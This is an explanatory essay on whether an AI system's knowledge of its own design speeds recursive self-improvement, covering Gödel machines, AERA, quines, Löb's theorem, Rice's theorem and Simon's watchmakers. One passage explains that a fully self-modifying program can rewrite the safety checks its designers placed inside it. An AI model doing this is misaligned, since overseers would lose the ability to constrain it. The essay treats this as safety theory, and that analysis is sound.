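# Does a system's understanding of its own design speed recursive self-improvement?

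## What it means for an AI system to understand its own design

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successors, better at producing further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He also argued that people would have to learn more about the brain, or about thought, or both, before they could build the first such machine.

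Whether a machine needs the same kind of knowledge to improve itself is a separate, open question. An AI could study how it works, find the weak points and fix them. It could also try many changes more or less blindly and keep whatever scores well on a test. Early writers tended to imagine the first approach. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes a 1960s forecast by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which the machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". A self-model, in this sense, is a system's representation of how it works, which it can use to predict its behaviour or the effect of a change.

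*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, defines recursive self-improvement as AI advancing its own research and development, and uses "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. In the narrowest version, AI systems produce better code and better designs for the next generation's architectures, training algorithms and chips. Better data and a division of labour among many agents can also drive this feedback. A system's knowledge of its own design is most directly relevant to the narrowest version, because there the design is what changes.

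### The parts of an AI agent

A current AI agent consists of weights, training code and data, and a scaffold. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network, often many billions of them, that determine what the network does. Training, not a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting each one in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. The training code defines the network's architecture and makes these adjustments, and the data are the text, images and exercises that the network learns from. The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the trained network, and it turns a model that only outputs text into an agent that can open files, run programs and check the results.

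Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the hands do more without changing the hands themselves. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it. In later rounds, the agent can check patches it could not check before, though its weights are the same.

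The weights, scaffold and prompts of an AI system differ a lot in how legible they are, meaning how well a reader, human or machine, can tell what each piece does and what changing it would do. The weights are opaque. Anyone who has the file can run the network and test it, but the numbers aren't labeled. Interpretability research, which works out what the internal parts of a network compute, has recovered some of the structure, but most of it remains obscure. Most of the scaffold is fully legible, because a programmer or a coding model can read a function and say what would happen if its time limit doubled. Prompts are only partly legible. They are in plain English, but the effect of rewording one depends on the weights, so people usually find it out by trying.

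Training code poses the same problem on a larger scale. A competent engineer can read every line and still not know how changing one would affect the network until someone runs the training. It is also hard to tell what a million training documents contribute together, even though each one is easy to read.

Most systems that modify themselves today change their scaffold, the legible part of their design. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts such systems by the layer they change: prompts and context, stored memories and skills, weights, or scaffolding code. All of these except the weights are part of the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-known agent that rewrites "its own code", changes its scaffold but not its model's weights.

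### Access, description and prediction

The claim that an AI system understands its own design may mean that the system has access to its source code, that it has a description of its design, or that it can predict what a change to its design will do. Arguments that start with one of these meanings and end with another cause a lot of confusion.

Access means that the system can open the files that make it up, and perhaps edit them. It is easy to provide. An agent working in a folder that contains its own scaffold has access to the scaffold, and an agent built on a downloadable model can also open the weights file, though that may not help it much. An extreme case from computer science is the quine, a program that prints its own source text in full without understanding any of it. Zhang and colleagues start from the theorem behind such programs, Kleene's second recursion theorem, and construct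 a program that runs a copy of its own code inside a simulated machine.

A description of a system is an account of what its parts are for and how they fit together. It may be a set of comments, a design document, or a self-model inside the system, and it can be far shorter than the system itself. John von Neumann, who began work on self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, concluded that such a machine needs a working body and a tape carrying a description of that body. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to self-improvement, but the description need not include every weight. A description can also be wrong, out of date, or about something slightly different. For example, a language model's explanation of how language models work may repeat textbook knowledge about a whole class of networks and reflect very little knowledge of the particular network that produced it.

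Prediction is the ability to tell what a change will do before running anything. This sense of understanding matters most for speed, since a system that predicts well wastes less effort on changes that fail. Neither access to the design nor a description of it guarantees good prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement. That rules out a perfect predictor, but a predictor could still be right most of the time about the changes anybody would actually try. Prediction can also require very little description. An engineer who has watched five hundred prompt edits succeed or fail may well guess the outcome of the next one better than chance, without any theory of the weights.

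Zhang and colleagues say that present language models have "quasi-introspection", meaning that they can monitor themselves to some extent but lack complete access to their own parts and full authority to change them. This is their assessment of current architectures, and they note that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

### Seed AI and the problem of trained networks

Early theorists of self-improvement wanted access, description and prediction together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since around 2000, coined the term "seed AI" for a program that would start with modest intelligence and repeatedly rewrite its own source code until it reached or passed the human level. According to *Seed AI*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry last updated in 2020, such a program has two distinguishing abilities. It must understand its source code, including the code's purpose and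 architecture, and it must be able to overhaul that code while remaining stable and keeping its original goals. The entry cites the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, as a rigorous specification.

Yudkowsky described more degrees of understanding than the wiki did. At the lowest stage, the AI rearranges code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. Next, it knows what pieces of code are for, so it can see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. Later, it can connect a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a memory comes to mind, to the specific algorithm responsible, and could then in principle invent and test new algorithms. At the highest stage, it can trace the connection from intelligence as a whole down to individual lines of source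 code. Yudkowsky warned that an AI able to invent algorithms would not necessarily invent better ones than the programmers already had.

All of this assumes a design clean enough to understand. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, explain why it once seemed reasonable to bet on such a design. In 2003, they recall, deep learning did not work and nothing else worked very well, so it seemed that progress would have to wait until people understood intelligence. They could then build something small and clean and let it take over improving itself. Soares and Bensinger maintain that their larger conclusion, that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly surpass humans, never depended on this picture. One reader objected that the institute, under its earlier name, had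 planned to build a seed AI, so the picture was more central than they allow. Both sides agree that Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose design could be understood.

In April 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate takes place, concluded that the deep learning systems that were actually built met neither of the two requirements for a seed AI. A search-like process selects these networks, and nothing in that process makes them modular, meaning divided into parts that interact little and can change separately. Even with good interpretability tools, the author argued, it would be hard to make the sort of improvement that programmers routinely make in well-written software. AI development would still have feedback loops, but they would run through training successors, and the cost of tens of millions to billions of dollars each time would slow them. The author,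 who disclaimed any technical grasp of machine learning, allowed that some future system might take its own weights apart the way a programmer takes apart a ten-line script, but thought that AI would have become dangerous for other reasons long before then.

One commenter replied that the author had looked for the source code in the wrong place. Weights are more like compiled code, the machine instructions that a compiler generates from a program and that hardly anybody reads. The real source is the code that defines the architecture, collects the data, trains the network, and runs the finished network, including the prompts. An AI that can program can read and rewrite all of it.

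The reply seems right about where AI developers make their changes. They rarely improve a model by altering its weights by hand, and instead change the training code or the data and train again. The analogy is much weaker as an account of what someone can learn by reading the code. A compiler preserves meaning, so a person who has read the source knows what the compiled program will do, and compiling it again may take minutes. Training code specifies how to find weights but not what those weights will compute, and a full-scale run can take months. An AI that has its own training code therefore has access to what developers would edit and a fair description of the process that made it, but it still has to run experiments to predict what the trained model will do.

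An earlier forum post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021), instead located the source code of a deep learning system in the network's circuit architecture. The 2023 author accepted that an AI could edit training code but doubted that it would gain much, arguing that capability would grow more slowly than computing power whatever the algorithm. The reply was that people learn with far less data and energy than networks do, so some design must allow large algorithmic gains. Commenters also disagreed about whether a system could learn to predict the effect of editing its weights directly, which is partly an empirical question.

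### Modifying, improving, and improving at improving

Yampolskiy distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification is any change a system makes to itself, useful or not. Some computer viruses, for example, scramble their own code to escape detection without changing the underlying algorithm. Self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, as when a genetic algorithm tunes a program's settings. A system can improve this way without getting better at making improvements, and returns diminish after the easy early gains. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at producing the next one, and it could replace the original algorithm with a different approach several times.

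A program can modify and improve itself without doing so recursively. Yampolskiy suggests that if a compiler that optimizes programs for speed processed its own source code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Adding hardware does not count as recursion either. Buying more memory only scales a system up, but engineering a faster kind of memory may leave it better at making improvements. Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct recursive improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect improvement, where people and AI systems develop the next version together.

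In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues, restating these levels in July 2026, put virtually all current language models and agents at the middle one. Newer schemes make finer distinctions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots that reuse learned skills, cites five levels proposed by Duan and colleagues, from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement. It claims only the lower three for its own system. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) objects that "self-improvement" has come to cover revising a single answer, training on one's own output, rewriting one's own code and conducting AI research. It classifies systems partly by how far the improvement loop runs without people.

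### What one improvement costs

To ask whether understanding speeds any of this up, it helps to have some simple accounting. A candidate is a proposed new version of a system that has not yet won acceptance. Let c be the cost of proposing and implementing a candidate, and e the cost of evaluation, which means running the candidate on tasks to find out whether it is better. If a share p of candidates help, the system goes through about 1/p of them for each one that it keeps. An accepted improvement then costs about

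(c + e) / p

in whatever unit one likes: money, hours, computing time. Take c = 1, e = 9 and p = 0.05. The system tries 20 candidates at a cost of 10 each, and pays 200 for one improvement. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real system.

| Case | c | e | p | Cost of one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 9 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Twice as many candidates help | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 100 |
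| Proposing and implementing costs half as much | 0.5 | 9 | 0.05 | 190 |
| Reading replaces 80% of evaluation | 1 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 56 |

Different kinds of understanding affect different variables. Clear documentation and modular code mostly lower c, because they make a change easier to write. Prediction raises p if the system uses it to choose what to try, and lowers e if the system uses it to discard candidates without running them. With these numbers, easier editing helps little because evaluation is assumed to take most of the resources. Even with c = 0, an improvement would still take 180 units, down from 200. With c = 9 and e = 1, the starting total is again 200, but halving c lowers it to 110, while replacing 80% of evaluation lowers it only to 184. How much legibility helps depends a good deal on whether writing or evaluating candidates takes more of a system's resources.

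The figure of 56 is also optimistic, because it assumes that reading uses no resources and makes no mistakes. If reading a candidate uses 1 unit of resources, the figure rises to 76. If the reader also rejects half of the candidates that would have helped, the figure rises to 152, which removes most of the saving. The formula leaves out the damage from harmful changes that the reader lets through, the size of each improvement, and the tendency of p to fall as the easy gains run out. In these terms, recursion means that accepted changes reduce c or e, or increase p, in later rounds.

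The formula measures a system's speed of improvement, not its ceiling, which is the best performance it can ever reach by a given route. Yampolskiy's compiler ends up about 24% faster than it began (1.20 × 1.03), whether each pass takes a second or a year. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove more generally that if quality has a fixed upper limit, all future gains together cannot exceed the distance left to that limit, so the gains must shrink toward zero. Picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling sooner but does not raise it. Raising the ceiling requires a larger set of reachable changes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set even when the weights are frozen, up to a limit that the weights impose.

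Understanding its own design might help a system reach the same limit sooner, or it might move the limit by suggesting changes that blind trial would never have found. These effects are difficult to tell apart in practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a coding agent revise its own work on 55 tasks from SWE-bench, a family of tests in which an agent must fix real issues in software repositories, and found that each extra round of revision gained less than the one before. Changes also tapered off across 401 real development sessions with AI, but they did so in much the same way in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. An observer therefore cannot tell from a levelling curve alone whether a system has reached its limit or is running out of work to do.

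## Theory: what provable self-rewriting requires

The Gödel machine relies on prediction as fully as a self-improving system can, since it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, presents proof as a way to replace slow tests of behaviour with faster deductions about their results. The design is a useful extreme case because its self-description is as complete as possible. If something still slows or prevents its improvement, a complete self-description does not fix that problem.

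### The Gödel machine

The machine is a computer whose memory, at any time step, is a string of bits that hold inputs from the environment, outputs, and the software. The software initially consists of a problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful ways to rewrite the software, including the searcher itself.

A formula called the utility function defines what counts as useful. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

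u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the last time step. The formula accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, which could have been spent earning rewards.

The searcher reasons from axioms stored in the software:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might state that the counter pointing to the current instruction goes up by one unless a jump is due.
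- Reward axioms put a value on certain inputs and a cost on computation and physical actions.
- Environment axioms state what the designers know about how the world responds. They can be very weak, for example that the world follows some computable probability distribution.
- Standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and string handling allow proofs about uncertain future states.
- Initial-state axioms give the text of the starting software, bit by bit.
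- Utility axioms contain the formula for u.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write the proofs. A technique can fetch an axiom, apply a rule of inference to theorems it already has, or propose a piece of code, called switchprog, to carry out a rewrite. None of the instructions can add a false step to a proof. Even this machine relies partly on observation, because one instruction reads part of the memory and records the contents as a theorem. This instruction is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

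Schmidhuber adapts Leonid Levin's universal search to choose which techniques to run. Each technique w is a program with a starting probability P(w). If the language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, P(w) can be K^−l, so shorter programs start with higher probabilities. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i and gives it 2^i × P(w) steps. The number of steps doubles with each phase, so every technique eventually gets as much time as it needs. If technique w would produce the required proof in f steps, the search takes at most a small multiple of f / P(w) steps.

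The search ends when a technique proves what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether the machine hands control to switchprog at time t₁ (1) or keeps its present software and continues searching (0). Once the machine has the proof, it checks that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, and waits until t₁ to hand over control. Switchprog can then rewrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, but not the clock or the input channel. A new utility function has to be better according to the old one, which stops the machine from giving itself imaginary rewards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) gives a similar condition, that the option to self-modify is harmless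 if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal", but this means only that switching now is worth more than waiting. If the machine does not switch, its present software continues to search and may find a better rewrite later, so the value of not switching already includes everything the search would find. The new program need not be the best one that exists, since the search might never have found that one.

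The guarantee also depends on the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent of this kind must assume prior probabilities for its environments, and concludes that the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about proof in an uncertain world by saying that the axioms can include probability theory and that the utility is an expected value anyway. That makes the proofs possible, but they show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not that the starting probabilities are correct.

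### Why complete self-description did not make it practical

The bound on the search includes a constant factor that can be enormous. Suppose the language for proof techniques has 16 instructions and the shortest useful technique is 20 instructions long. Its probability is then 16^−20, and the search may take about 10^24 steps for each step the technique needs. At a trillion steps per second, that is roughly 38,000 years per step. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a method can be optimal in the mathematical sense, which ignores constant factors, and still be useless. Schmidhuber hoped that early rewrites would speed up the searcher and remove the constant, but the machine must first find those rewrites with the slow searcher.

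Designers could shorten the proofs by supplying stronger axioms. Schmidhuber ends with the open practical question of which generally useful theorems they should build in. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber himself, observe in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine. They add that its searcher needs either very powerful axioms, which require great foresight from the programmer, or a search that probably takes too much computation to run. The proof must also show that the rewrite is better than continuing to search, and that all the later rewrites it leads to will remain beneficial.

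They add that the Gödel machine is too abstract to give any hints about the software it is rewriting, which is its own. The initial-state axioms list every bit of that software, but they don't mark which parts are slow, which parts depend on each other, or where a change is likely to help. Even with perfect access and a complete description, the machine still has to work out the effect of each change from first principles. In terms of the cost formula, it can replace evaluation with proof, but the proof may require far more resources than the evaluation would have.

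Some target theorems would be easy to prove. The machine only has to show whether rewriting or not rewriting has the higher utility, without computing either value, and Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher might be simple to justify. Learned theorem provers have also made proof search much less hopeless than blind enumeration was in 2003. But the machine still needs axioms that describe the environment well enough to prove that a rewrite is worth making.

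Other improvements have no proof at all. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value is among them. This does not trouble Schmidhuber, who argues that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely adopt unproven changes that did well in trials. Later agents named after the Gödel machine do the same, testing their rewrites instead of proving that they help.

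### Constraining the design and judging by experience

Nivel and colleagues also aim for a system that rewrites itself, but they don't require proofs. Their architecture, AERA, stores what it has learned as a large number of very small rules, which they call models. Each model links a left-hand pattern to a right-hand pattern that should follow it. The system runs a model forwards to make a prediction and backwards to turn a goal into a sub-goal. Planning and learning emerge from running many models at once, so there is no separate planner to redesign.

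The system keeps a record of how reliable each model is. When a prediction fails, or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, it builds new models of what might have caused the surprise. A new model starts with low reliability, so it has little influence until evidence for it builds up, and the system deletes models that keep failing. Nivel and colleagues argue that adding and deleting models is therefore always safe enough to allow, and that the surviving models will be "the best available – not the best possible". Both c and e stay low because a small rule takes little effort to write and disturbs little else, and the system evaluates it during its ordinary work.

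This approach also needs a legible design, though of a different kind from the Gödel machine's. The architecture has to represent its own parts in a uniform, transparent form, and it stores traces of its own operation in memory the same way it stores sensory inputs. The self-improvement is "bounded" because the executive program that runs the models never changes, and the designers exclude the management of motivations from rewriting so that the system cannot remove its own constraints.

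Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, which watched two people hold an interview and then took over either role. The simple version, with instructions to move objects on a table, took about 2.5 minutes and 17 turns of observation. A harder version, about recycling and with a vocabulary of 100 words, took about 20 hours and 8,000 turns. The team found no errors in S1's behaviour afterwards in either case. S1 had never seen an interviewee talk for too long at the start of an interview. When one did so deliberately, S1 interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

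The experiment is good evidence that a small seed of code can grow into a working skill by adding and discarding small rules. It is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because the team measured S1's conversation, not whether it became better at learning, and did not compare S1 with a system whose parts were larger or harder to read. They also say it was too early to judge whether the approach would scale.

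### How a program can contain its own description

The Gödel machine's software contains axioms, and the axioms contain the text of the software. This looks circular, and a literal copy would indeed be impossible, since any part of a finite text is shorter than the whole. A program gets around the problem by storing a shorter description of itself and the instructions for expanding it. The following line of Python is a quine that works this way:

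```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole line, with a gap, marked %r, where the string itself belongs. The last instruction fills the gap with a quoted copy of s and prints the result, which is the original line. The program uses s both as a template and as data to copy. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine also uses its tape in both ways. A constructor follows the tape as building instructions, and a copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

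Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this trick from printing to any computation. Let f be any procedure that takes a program text and always returns another program text. The theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly like f(e). The proof is short:

1. For any program text u, let d(u) be the program "run u on its own text, then run whatever program text comes out".
2. Let v be the program that takes any text x and outputs f(d(x)).
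3. Let e be d(v). Running e means running v on its own text, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e), and then running that.

So e does whatever f(e) does. If f(x) is the program "print x", then e is a quine. If f(x) is the program "simulate x for T steps, score the result and output a modified version of x", then e does this to its own text. Zhang and colleagues use this construction to define what they call an introspective self-improvement program. Its successor can do the same, which gives a sequence of self-modifying programs. Any ordinary programming language can express such constructions.

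### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues think this kind of self-reference marks a real boundary. They start from von Neumann's remark that machines below some minimum size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines at least as complex as themselves. By analogy, they propose an "introspection threshold" for AI. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with working code, a complete description of that code, and an interpreter that can expand the description. Systems without this structure would stall, degrade or keep depending on outside help.

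They prove several theorems about their formal model. The completeness theorem shows that a program with this structure can turn itself into any other program through a finite chain of self-modifications. It can replace any part of its working code, including the engine that makes the modifications. To do that, it writes the new engine into memory as inactive data, redirects control to it, and then overwrites the old one. If the program accepts only changes with a formal proof, and searches for those proofs as Schmidhuber's does, it makes exactly the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. It then has the same optimality guarantee, and presumably needs as much computation for the search.

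In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues prove a necessity theorem. A finite system must contain a description of itself if it can compute and make any chosen edit to any part of its code, leaving the rest unchanged, and nothing outside supplies the code. They consider an empty edit, which changes nothing. To carry it out, the system must output its entire code. It cannot store a literal copy, so it must store a description and expand it.

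The argument depends heavily on the condition about outside supply, yet operators routinely give agents their own files. An agent with its own scaffold in its working folder needs no internal description of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this exception but reply that such a system is not autonomous, because it still depends on external support. That definition of autonomy is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the agent with the folder to improve more slowly than one that reconstructs the same text from within.

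The proof also seems to assume that a system writes out each successor in full, as the formal model requires, but many programs edit in place. A program that overwrites line 40 of a file doesn't have to read or reproduce the other lines, so an edit that changes nothing requires no self-description. Real systems also rarely need to be able to change every part of themselves. An agent could get much better by rewriting a tenth of its scaffold, and the theorem would not apply to it.

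The theorems also don't address speed. In the proof of completeness, the program goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and accepts each one until it reaches the text it needs. If it began with an empty string, reaching a particular string of 100 bits, about twelve characters, would take more than 10^30 steps. The program could get there in one step if it were given the right string, but finding that string is the hard part. Complete self-modification makes every improvement reachable but does not raise p, the share of candidates that help.

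As evidence for the conjecture, Zhang and colleagues point out that current self-improvement loops level off, often after a few rounds. A missing self-description could cause this, but so could a shortage of reliable feedback, a fixed ceiling or the exhaustion of easy gains, and we cannot use the theorems to determine which is responsible. Zhang and colleagues add that crossing the threshold would not guarantee steadily better performance, and they leave open whether the transition would be sharp or gradual.

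Completeness does affect safety, because a program that can reach every version of its own code can reach versions without the safety rules its designers wrote there. A check inside the program that vetoes such changes gives no lasting protection, since the program can rewrite the check too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a boundary outside the program's reach can guarantee a rule unconditionally. Nivel and colleagues' decision to keep the executive and the management of motivations out of the rewriting fits this conclusion. Again, Zhang and colleagues' result concerns what is possible and does not estimate how likely a system is to remove its rules.

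### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A system that acts only on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in their work on "tiling" agents, whose properties should repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent takes an action b only if its formal theory T proves that b is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one at a time, because a more capable successor will think of actions that the agent did not. It has to base its trust on general reasoning about the successor, without predicting each action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists "Vingean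 reflection" among the problems in designing highly reliable agents.

The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves safe really is safe. If □φ means "T proves φ", the agent must be able to prove

□safe(b) → safe(b)

for every action b. By Löb's theorem, however, if T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T also proves φ outright. A theory that proved the guarantee for every action would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A theory that proves only true things cannot give that guarantee about itself.

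The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Let ψ be a sentence that T can prove equivalent to "□ψ → φ", meaning "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ → φ, by the meaning of ψ. It would prove □ψ as well, since T can check its own proofs, and so it would prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
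2. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this means that T proves □ψ → φ. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
3. T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T can prove that theory sound. But then, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes, each agent must have a weaker theory than the one before. A line of agents meant to become more capable would lose some of its proving power in every generation.

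The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. If a rewrite helps by freeing computing time for the problem solver, the machine may be able to prove this without relying on future proofs. If the rewrite is supposed to help because the new version will later find better ones, the machine seems to need an assurance it cannot have, that whatever its axioms prove is true. Schmidhuber says that the proof of the first rewrite already covers all the later ones. He is right about what the target theorem means, but this doesn't show that the machine could ever prove the theorem in such cases.

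*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the obstacle also arises outside formal provability. Standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can form reflective sentences of this kind. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency while still giving a defensible account of knowledge and belief.

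Other remedies change what the agent has to prove. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper itself proposes adding a notion of what a system may assert, separate from what it can prove, and letting the system affirm its soundness in those terms. It also mentions the cruder option of limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

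Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle entirely. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch such results. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

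Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its entire policy (its response to every possible observation) in a single calculation. The theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent arrives at it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They are not very satisfied with this result, because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust anyone.

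An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks such an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. The agent would then have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination failures do not occur, and they admit that this comes close to assuming what they want to prove.

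Fairness also removes much of the reason for self-improvement. A rewrite that makes the same decisions in half the time has no value in this model, because only the decisions count and the time and resources used to calculate them are ignored. The theorems concern whether an ideal agent would stay as it is, and do not help estimate how fast a limited agent could improve.

Löb's theorem is thus a serious obstacle to a system that requires a general proof before it accepts an equally powerful successor. A system that instead scores the successor on a thousand tasks needs no such proof, so it avoids the obstacle but loses the guarantee that a proof would provide.

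### What undecidability leaves open

Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to prove that no general procedure can recognise improvements. Under that theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. For example, a candidate could be "run q, then do the job better than the present version", where q is any program. This candidate is an improvement only if q eventually stops, so a procedure that could always recognise improvements could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

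This is less of a problem in practice, because a system can run a candidate for a fixed number of steps and score what it does in that time, which always gives an answer. Zhang and colleagues build such a step limit into their own construction. Schmidhuber similarly points out that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

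A system can also restrict the programs it considers. Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that must give the right answer for every program. A system can write candidates in a simple style, with a limit on every loop and a precise statement of what each part must do, and attach a proof to each candidate. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and usually fast. The system would lose some improvements by rejecting good candidates that lacked proofs, but it could rely on the proved properties of the ones it kept. It could prove that a new sorting routine always sorts correctly, but "is a better researcher" has no comparable formal statement.

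*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) formalizes the role of structure in a small setting. A learner asks a teacher yes-or-no questions about an unknown rule and must determine when it can safely stop relying on the teacher. In one example, the rule depends only on the last three binary digits of a number. If the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, the third answer follows from the first two, so two different rules can give the same three answers and still disagree about 1. A learner that knows the structure can ask about 3, 5 and 1 instead, and is then certain of the answer for every number.

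Lu proves that no general method can extract this sort of structural information from arbitrary programs, even when it only has to tell two candidate programs apart. Using the information is easy once somebody has supplied it. Lu also proves that a program that revises itself can only solve problems in the class that was computable with its original resources, however much it changes its own improvement procedure. That class is defined without regard to running time, so the result doesn't limit how much faster the program can become.

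In Lu's experiments, learners faced rules with 8, 12 or 16 unknown parts, and informative examples were sometimes rare. In the hardest condition, a learner that waited for such examples could certify its rule in only 4.83% of trials before its budget ran out. One that knew the structure and could choose its questions succeeded every time with 8, 12 or 16 answers. A purely statistical learner stopped using its teacher in 90.67% of trials, with an average error of 0.335%, well within the permitted 2%, but it had no guarantee for every input. The designers had supplied the structure, which belonged to the task and not to the learner's own code. A self-improving system would have a comparable advantage if its designers had written down what each part must do, because a few well-chosen checks could then cover cases that ordinary testing would miss.

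## Modularity in design theory, simulated evolution and early self-modifying programs

A modular structure might speed up improvement even when nothing understands the system, because a blind change does less damage when the parts interact little. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the classic argument for a similar idea in 1962. Biologists later tested related ideas by evolving small networks on computers.

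### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers phone them often, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

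Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Simon compares them with three ratios:

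- Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Tempus therefore takes about 20 × 20,000 / 111 times as long, which Simon gives as roughly 4,000.

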